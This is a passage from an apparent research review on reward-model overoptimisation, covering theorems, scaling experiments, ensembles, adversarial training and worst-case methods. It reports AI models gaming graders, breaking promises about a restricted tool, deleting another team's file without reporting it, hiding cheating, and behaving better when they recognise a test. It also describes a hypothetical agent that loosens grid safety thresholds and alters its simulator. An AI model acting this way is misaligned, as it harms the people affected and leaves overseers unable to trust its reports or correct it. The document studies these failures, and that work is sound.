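The same assumption inflates the attainability factor. A long record includes events that the agent can't control. If just 100 of them are like coin tosses, no exact record has an attainability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the minimum is about 3 × 10³⁰ bits even with B = 0.01. That many bits would be prohibitive, but the figure holds only if knowing how people value one record gives the agent no information about how they value a record that differs in a single coin toss.

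Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and that rewards for different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a group. They argue that this would hardly help in the coding example. If the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, a group is no more attainable than a single outcome.

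The assumption of equal attainability is doubtful. Suppose people don't care about the 100 coin tosses, so all 2¹⁰⁰ records that differ only in the tosses belong to one group. In each environment the tosses come out one way, so the agent can attain at most one of these records. But if it can always attain that one, the group's attainability is 1, and the minimum drops from 3 × 10³⁰ to 2.3 bits.

Real values presumably fall between these extremes, because people care about some of the events and not others. The second theorem only partly relaxes independence, since knowing about one group still reveals nothing about the rest. But someone who objects to a blackout in one city will probably object to one in the next, and a learner could use that. The coding example therefore doesn't establish that a safe reward needs terabytes, though the theorem does show that the information required grows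 quickly when many different situations each need a separate judgement. This requirement is only a minimum, so a proxy that meets it could still be unsafe.

### How likely is a catastrophic proxy?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy isn't a natural one, and they expect that under a strong guarantee the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people's values. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a description of values is almost a one-bit change, yet produces the worst possible result. It adds that small changes usually have small effects. For instance, when the loss from a bad choice is shaped like a bowl, a small change in the parameters moves the optimum only slightly. The note predicts that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximate values that might end up in an AI system would be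 catastrophic and that another non-trivial fraction would be good, but it doesn't calculate either fraction.

Calculating the probability would require a prior, which assigns a probability to each proxy that training might produce. A natural choice is to make simpler functions more likely, and there is evidence that machine learning has such a bias. Describing a spike at exactly the worst state takes extra words, so a bias towards short descriptions should make such a spike less likely. But the length of a description depends on the language. In the formal theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. According to Cross and colleagues, the choice of machine can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small. A useful answer would therefore need a machine whose bias matches that of a real training process.

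*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) studies an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value from a continuous range. The agent's choice depends more on how smoothly the error in its estimates varies between actions than on how large the error is. For example, suppose that the true value falls by c·d² at a distance d from the best action, and that the error changes by at most s per unit of distance. If the agent picks an action at distance d, the error there must be at least c·d² higher than at the best action to make up for the lost value, but it can be at most s·d higher. The distance is therefore at most s/c, and the loss is at most s²/c. With c = 1 and s = 0.01, the agent loses no more than 0.0001. Adding the same error to every action causes no further loss, because the agent still picks the same action.

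In the one-number world above, the spike has a slope of about 3,300, so a modest limit on slopes would rule it out. *Fast Convergence* shows that errors are smooth enough in many standard models from operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems. Nobody has yet proved this for reward models trained on human judgements.

Smoothness may also be too weak a condition when the world has many dimensions. Suppose that neither the true value nor the proxy can change by more than 5 per unit of distance. If the proxy overrates the worst state by 1, it must overrate every state within a distance of 0.1. In a world described by one number, that region covers at least a tenth of all states, so random tests would soon find it, but in a world described by 100 numbers, it covers less than 10⁻¹³⁹ of them. No realistic test would sample such a region, so safety there depends entirely on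 how the learner generalises from the states people did test.

### When low training error does guarantee low regret

Regret is the true value that an agent gives up by following its policy instead of a better one. Skalse and colleagues, who developed the STARC distance, argue that low error in training does not guarantee low regret. Their reason is that accuracy on a test set holds only for the kind of data in the test, and optimising a reward function inevitably changes the data.

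We can bound the effect of this change. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error under the baseline distribution. For any policy, let C be the average, over the options it produces, of the policy's probability of producing an option divided by the baseline probability. A higher C means that the baseline covers the policy less well. A policy that picks at random from the top fraction q has C = 1/q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under the policy is at most ε·√C. A policy that often produces options that were rare in the tests can therefore have much larger errors than those measured in the tests.

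An agent that maximises the proxy picks a policy whose proxy score is at least as high as that of the truly best policy. It can lose true value only if the proxy's errors favour its choice, so its regret is at most the average error under its own policy plus the average error under the best policy. Nobody knows in advance which policy will score highest on the proxy, so the baseline has to cover every candidate well. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) makes the same distinction between a "greedy" learner, which needs good coverage of all policies, and a "pessimistic" one, which discounts poorly tested options and needs good coverage only of the best policy.

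Low training error therefore guarantees low regret if no option is too rare. When every option has a baseline probability of at least m, C can't exceed 1/m, and the regret is at most 2ε/√m. If the rarest option has a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires ε to be below 0.00005. In a continuous world, m is zero and the guarantee disappears, which agrees with the spike theorem. A language model has a finite number of possible answers, but some long ones are so improbable that the guarantee is useless in practice.

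Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied algorithms that can draw any number of responses from a base language model and see a reward model's score for each. They proved that every such algorithm has a worst case in which its regret is at least ¼·ε·√C, where C now belongs to the policy it is compared with (and is at least 16). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the worst-case regret is at least 0.025 against a policy that picks from the best hundredth of responses, and at least 0.25 against one that picks from the best ten-thousandth. More computation can't reduce this limit, because it comes from the reward model's errors.

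Best-of-n selection does worse. It makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the average error is at most ε·√n. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1, the entire range of rewards, for 10,000. Huang and colleagues showed that regret does grow this fast in some cases, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If n is too small, however, there may be no good response to select. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case regret is proportional to about ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces this regret by a factor of only about 100.

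Their alternative is a pessimistic algorithm that subtracts a penalty for the chi-squared divergence. Because this divergence equals (C − 1)/2, the penalty limits C directly, unlike a KL penalty. For example, the policy in the third section that occasionally scores above a million has a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats, but its C is about 10 billion. With a chi-squared penalty of the right strength, the worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that bound.

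Setting the right strength requires estimates of ε and C, which developers may not have. *Pointwise or Pairwise* describes a similar difficulty with its own pessimistic method, which needs an upper limit on how badly the best available reward model fits. A worst-case limit may be too crude to be useful.

Even when researchers know the true reward function, it can be hard to measure how far another one is from it. Skalse and colleagues tested their distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, where they could compute everything exactly. A standard version of the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the regret from optimising the wrong reward function, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures. In a simulated environment with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically should have had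 a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for two exact opposites was 1.71.

For human values, there is no true reward to compare with, so developers who train a reward model on people's judgements can measure only how well it predicts those judgements. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, the measured error could be close to zero while the true ε is large, and these guarantees would not apply to what people really value.

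## What happens when learned values are optimised hard in experiments?

Researchers can't measure how far optimisation lowers the true value unless they know the true value of every output, and having people judge them all would cost too much. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, and treated the score this "gold" model gave an answer as the answer's true value, V. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In each pair of answers from a version of GPT-3, the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as the better one. To make proxies, Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

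They then optimised answers against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Because V is the output of a network, the experiment measures how well one model imitates another under optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

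### Where the curves peak

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope for best-of-n is α − 2βd, so its peak is at d = α/(2β). The slope for reinforcement learning is α − β log d − β, so its peak is where log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

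| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain in gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Using 32,000 samples would lose only 5 per cent of that gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples. A best-of-n experiment can therefore easily stop before any clear decline, even if optimising the proxy further would eventually do harm.

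Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula can hold under unlimited optimisation pressure, because both curves fall for ever, whereas a fixed gold model has a lowest score among texts of limited length. The curves therefore describe the measured range, and we can't use them to determine whether optimising a proxy without limit would be catastrophic.

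Some newer training methods learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as measured by GPT-4's preferences. Both the reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in d (the form of the best-of-n formula) fitted well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

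### What larger models and more data achieve

Larger proxies did better. With reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, but β was smaller for larger ones. A small change in β can move the peak a long way. If β falls from a third of α to a quarter of it, the peak comes at 7.4 times the previous KL divergence, and the gain there roughly doubles.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal errors on test comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

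Gao and colleagues compared answer-writing models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so it did not exploit the proxy's errors much sooner. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

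They didn't find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is at most

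σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that any given response is a possible answer to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. In the most favourable case, p = 1, a set of 600 comparisons allows a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and pressure beyond about 7 nats can't raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons the limit is 5.2 standard deviations. So 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 per cent.

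Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, which is about 8 nats. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, a line in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a line in M explained only 57 per cent. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

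This law describes how high the peak is, not how far the reward falls afterwards. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof can't cause a fall. It scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so any policy with a higher average score also has a higher average true reward. A shortage of data therefore can't explain a decline by itself. A decline also requires a reward model that makes incorrect inferences from the data it has.

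### Checking programs by running them

In programming, researchers don't need a gold model, because they can run a program to see whether it works. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used this to compare two ways of choosing among candidate programs. Each task has a hidden four-step program, whose steps are drawn from six operations such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate's true value is the share of eight test inputs on which it gives the right output.

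One checker runs each candidate program. The other is a simple statistical model that predicts a candidate's value from its length and from how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurs. Reddy and Karmakar fitted this model to 1,000 random programs for each task.

Across 60 tasks, a randomly chosen candidate had an average value of 0.08. Choosing among 2,048 candidates by execution raised this to 0.83. With the learned checker, the average peaked near 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the checker's own scores kept rising.

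Execution defines the true value here, so choosing by execution is bound to improve results as the number of candidates grows. This makes the contrast with the learned checker less informative. The experiment shows what a perfect proxy would achieve, but it doesn't show that people could build one for a goal such as honesty. The learned checker was also extremely crude, and its final result was still slightly better than a random pick.

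Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment with ten operations, about 10 billion possible programs and two learned checkers. Contrary to their prediction, the weaker checker did not collapse. Its choices reached 0.191 with 256 candidates and scored 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. The stronger checker's choices improved throughout, from 0.06 to 0.36.

Both learned checkers still fell further and further behind execution. With 4,096 candidates, the weaker one achieved 32 per cent of what execution achieved and the stronger one 59 per cent. The weaker checker's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the true values, so it should have achieved about half of what execution did if scores and true values were normally distributed. As in the third section, correlation across all options was a poor predictor of results among the top-scoring ones.

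A further test had language models rate real Python programs without running them. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 84 to 73 per cent of what a perfect checker would have achieved. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 86 to 82 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The best available candidate improves as the number grows, so the chosen programs did not necessarily get worse. Even with 32 candidates, the test applied only about 2.5 nats of optimisation pressure.

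### Two training runs that collapsed

Reinforcement learning can produce a much sharper decline. Reddy and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write Python, rewarding it with a simple learned checker that they fitted once and then left unchanged. Over 400 steps, the checker's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The share of real tests the programs passed peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, by which time the model was writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long.

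The KL divergence was then only 1.35 nats, far below the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI reported reaching on tasks such as summarisation before performance declined. A small divergence evidently doesn't protect against overoptimisation when the proxy is this weak. However, this was a single run. In a parallel run that used the real tests as the reward, the pass rate also fell, from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46 by the end, so overoptimisation may not explain all of the decline.

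In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a hand-written proxy instead of a learned one. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions, and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50 to 7 per cent.

Missing answers were the main cause of that result, although it looks like a total loss of legal ability. The model could write at most 256 tokens and had to put its answer at the end. Because the proxy rewarded length and not answers, the responses grew until they hit the limit, which usually cut the answer off. Only 11 per cent of responses contained a properly formatted answer, down from 90 per cent. Of those roughly 35 responses, 66 per cent were correct, compared with 56 per cent before training, but the sample is too small to show that the model's ability survived.

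The result closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted features. The token limit is a fixed budget, an answer uses part of it, and the proxy doesn't reward answering. Sahoo and Shenk don't yet know whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing it with a higher token limit would help settle that.

### Models that side with their grader

All these experiments track a proxy outside the model. Training can also leave a model with a goal that only correlated with high scores. For example, the model might seek the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores its work. Such a model is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, it behaves exactly like a model that pursues their intentions.

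Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set described a grader that rewards one style of code and developers who want another, and the other set swapped the styles. If the copies then differ in the direction of the styles their supposed graders reward, the model is sensitive to what it thinks will earn reward, which Højmark and colleagues call "reward-seeking".

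They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the shift toward the grader happened simply because later versions absorbed the documents better.

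Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't complete the task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

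The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion didn't make it dishonest. When it was told that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its word nearly every time. Its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to earn reward, which is worrying when there is no grader or a poor one.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and to a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains that cheating and reward-seeking do not always occur together. A model may skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without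 any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly.

The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, although they come from one training run. They don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because the method doesn't distinguish this from pursuing the grader's approval as a means to something else.

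### How often released agents cheat

Several organisations now measure cheating in finished models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

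Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The proxy was free space, which didn't account for the other team's needs.

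The wide range shows that strong optimisation in training doesn't lead to a single rate of cheating. But the tracker compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show how cheating changes as pressure on a single model rises. The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a different, unfinished benchmark and found rates of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Opus 5.5.

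Cheating is also difficult to detect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by building known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This works only for the loopholes that the designers put there.

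Even an accurate cheating rate wouldn't show what a model values. Some cheating may be a narrow habit, though InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A low rate is ambiguous too, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In one scenario designed to tempt agents, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. peralice also thought at first that the automated grader had wrongly flagged some runs as cheating, then found on closer inspection that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

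## Can a learned value be made more robust?

Developers can combine a reward model with others, train its errors away, plan for errors they can't find, or replace the model before it does much harm. Each method relies on an assumption about the errors and fails when optimisation reaches an error that breaks that assumption.

### Combining several reward models

One reward model may overrate an answer by chance when another does not, so developers can combine the scores of several models, called an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues describe three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. Taking the mean can still let one faulty model steer the optimiser towards bad answers. Taking the lowest score protects against this as long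 as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

When developers maximise the average of U − β·KL, the best policy is the Boltzmann optimiser from the second section with k = 1/β, so overrating an answer by X multiplies its probability relative to correctly scored answers by e^(X/β). Suppose that one of five reward models overrates a bad answer by 1 point and the other four score it correctly. If β is 0.1 and the developers use only the faulty model, this factor is about 22,000. Averaging all five models cuts the error to 0.2 and the factor to 7.4. But if the developers then lower β to 0.02, the factor is about 22,000 again. If all five models share the error, averaging doesn't help at any β.

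*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these results. The loss from using a proxy grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. Optimising a large enough ensemble gives the same result as optimising the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but enlarging the ensemble does not remove errors that the members share.

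Real reward models share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each version for each task, giving 25 per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

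Such disagreement is useful in an ensemble. Ensembles whose members came from different initial runs withstood optimisation better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both did better than single models. But several faults survived in every ensemble. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every member made the same mistakes, possibly because all had learned from the same human judgements.

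Disagreement between reward models is also an unreliable warning sign. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlation between two models' disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers designed to exploit one of the models. Penalising disagreement therefore mostly adds noise until the optimiser reaches unusual answers. Ensembles also take more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a less demanding way to estimate uncertainty that works with any single reward model.

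### Finding the overrated answers first

Developers can also search for answers that a reward model overrates and add them to its training data. This is called adversarial training. Bukharin and colleagues, who work mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, do it in four steps:

1. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. It earns reward for answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low.
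2. Keep only the answers for which the gap between the two scores is far outside its usual range.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

They attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the attack's answer higher than one that human judges preferred. The table compares these attacks with optimising the target's score for too long.

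| Reward model | Success of trained attacker | Success of ordinary overoptimisation | What it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

The largest of these models was nearly as easy to fool as the others, even though the attacker had only 8 billion parameters.

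In a separate test, Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller reward models to resist the attack, which no longer worked after two rounds. Language models trained with the retrained reward model improved for two to three times as many steps as usual before their quality declined. The retraining mostly postponed this decline, and in a simulated version of the experiment it raised peak quality only slightly. On a standard accuracy test, the retrained model scored 84.0 per cent and an ordinary one 83.3 per cent, so the test would barely have shown the difference in robustness.

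The weakest step is the labelling. A low score from the second reward model is taken as proof that the attacker's answer is bad, and nobody checks. If both models overrate an answer, the search misses it, so adversarial training, like an ensemble, misses errors that its models share. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar to one another. When an attack stops working, this shows only that the reward model withstands that attacker. A more capable attacker might find errors that an 8-billion-parameter model can't.

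### Preparing for the worst true reward

Worst-case optimisation assumes only that the proxy has a known correlation, r, with the true reward under the base policy, so nobody has to find a particular error. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by this correlation, which doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches. Their remedy, ORPO, maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the penalty is larger when r is lower.

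Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. P is the new policy's average proxy reward, and C is the measure of coverage from the fifth section, which rises as the new policy more often does things that were rare under the base policy.

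Any true reward with correlation r is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes r·P to the new policy's true reward. Nobody knows the remainder, and in the worst case it is lowest exactly where the new policy goes more often than the proxy alone would explain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can't then be lower than −√(C − 1 − P²). The guaranteed true reward is therefore

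r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(C − 1 − P²).

For example, suppose the proxy is normally distributed under the base policy, and the new policy picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. The base policy's true reward is 0, and the unit is one standard deviation.

| Fraction kept | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true reward, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
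| 1 in 5 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | −1.78 | 1.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | −10.67 | −1.10 |

With r = 0.9, the guarantee is highest when we keep about the top fifth, and it turns negative when we keep less than about 4 per cent. Raising r to 0.99 lowers that cutoff to about 0.2 per cent. Even an excellent correlation therefore supports only limited selection, unless we know more about the errors.

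Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in five simulated tasks. The table gives rewards on the same scale, with the base policy at 0.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
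| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method had the better worst case in every task but the higher true reward in only two. That is a reasonable trade-off for protection against the worst case, but the protection is incomplete. The base policy would score exactly 0 in the worst case, so a perfect search would never return a policy that scored below 0. All five max-min policies scored below 0, so training hadn't found the best policy for the objective, and none of the five was guaranteed to improve on the base policy. In the language-model task, Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble, which raised the true reward on the original scale from 15.97 to 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO.

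Knowing more about the true reward helps. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with unknown weights. Under that assumption, its worst case was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the true rewards in these tasks included features that the proxies left out. When the worst case could involve those features too, it fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

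The method also depends on r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it when the true reward is unknown. In the traffic task they tried nine values, and seven produced a lower true reward than the base policy did. The guarantee and the reported worst cases both exclude anything the base policy never does, which is where a strong optimiser may be most likely to find a loophole.

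### Capping the score

The theorems about heavy tails suggest limiting how high a score can go. One way is to squeeze all scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a smooth, rising curve. This makes it less attractive to gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous score, but it keeps the options in the same order, so a search that takes the top-scoring option makes the same choice as before. The information theorem of Marklund and colleagues also covers this case, since it already assumes that true rewards lie between −1 and 1 and applies to any proxy, bounded or not.

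A hard cap does change the order, because all the options above it tie. In the example from the third section, true value is standard normal and one option in a million has an error of 100. Without a cap, keeping only the top millionth gives an average true value of 0. Suppose instead that the developers cap the score at 4 and the optimiser picks among the tied options in their baseline proportions. About 32 options in a million reach the cap on merit and one reaches it by error, so the average true value is 4.1, however strong the optimisation is.

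The cap has to be set at the right level, though. With a cap of 3, the average true value is a safe but lower 3.3. With a cap of 5, fewer than one option in three million has a true value that high, so most of the tied options are errors and the average drops to 1.2. To set the cap well, developers need to know roughly how common large errors are compared with real successes. They also need the optimiser to break ties neutrally. If the erroneous options are easier to produce, an optimiser that breaks ties in favour of easier options will choose them under any cap.

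### Changing the proxy along the way

All the theorems about omitted features assume that the proxy stays the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if people keep changing it. In Neth's account, they define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. At each stage, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive features, and the other features stay fixed. The optimiser therefore moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under Compactness, this process converges to the best attainable state.

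For example, suppose the true value is x + y + z, the budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 26, and the world starts at (4, 3, 1), which is worth 8. Another unit of z uses the least of the budget and another unit of x uses the most, so the proxy is x + z and y stays at 3. Maximising the proxy brings x and z to 3.17 each and raises the true value to 9.34. The most sensitive feature is now y, and further changes of proxy raise the true value to its maximum of 9.35. If y had not been held fixed, maximising x + z would have reduced y to 0 and the true value to 7.3, below the initial 8.

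Neth objects that people use a proxy because some things are hard to measure, and this remedy requires measuring those things. Any feature may need to enter the proxy at some stage, so people must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities requires measuring the true value. People must also hold the omitted features constant, which is hard when they can't observe them. These objections seem logically correct to me, but they count against the guarantee more than against the general idea of changing the proxy, which Neth agrees can sometimes prevent failure.

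He suggests a more modest version, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop when they notice that things are getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. The method doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since the true value may fall from the start. It also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off, and that people will notice the decline while they can still reverse it, though in the railway example the first sign of trouble might be the crash.

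Marklund and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with fixing failures one at a time. They imagine a coding agent that manages software for a power grid and is scored by a proxy that counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers who know about this trick can change the proxy to exclude it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

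Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep learning people's preferences while it works. People could give feedback on what they see it do, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could pick up evidence about people's wishes from its surroundings. They don't prove that this would prevent catastrophe, but the simplest case of their theorem shows why it might help. In that case, the designer has to cover every group of outcomes that might be attainable. If the agent first finds out which group is attainable and then asks, it needs to learn only one good outcome. With a million groups and the figures used earlier, the minimum information needed drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

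The saving is real only if people's answers are good. They would have to judge outcomes before the agent acts, even though the agent understands those outcomes much better than they do. If they approve a plan that only looks good, online learning will add their mistake to the proxy.

### Can repair keep pace?

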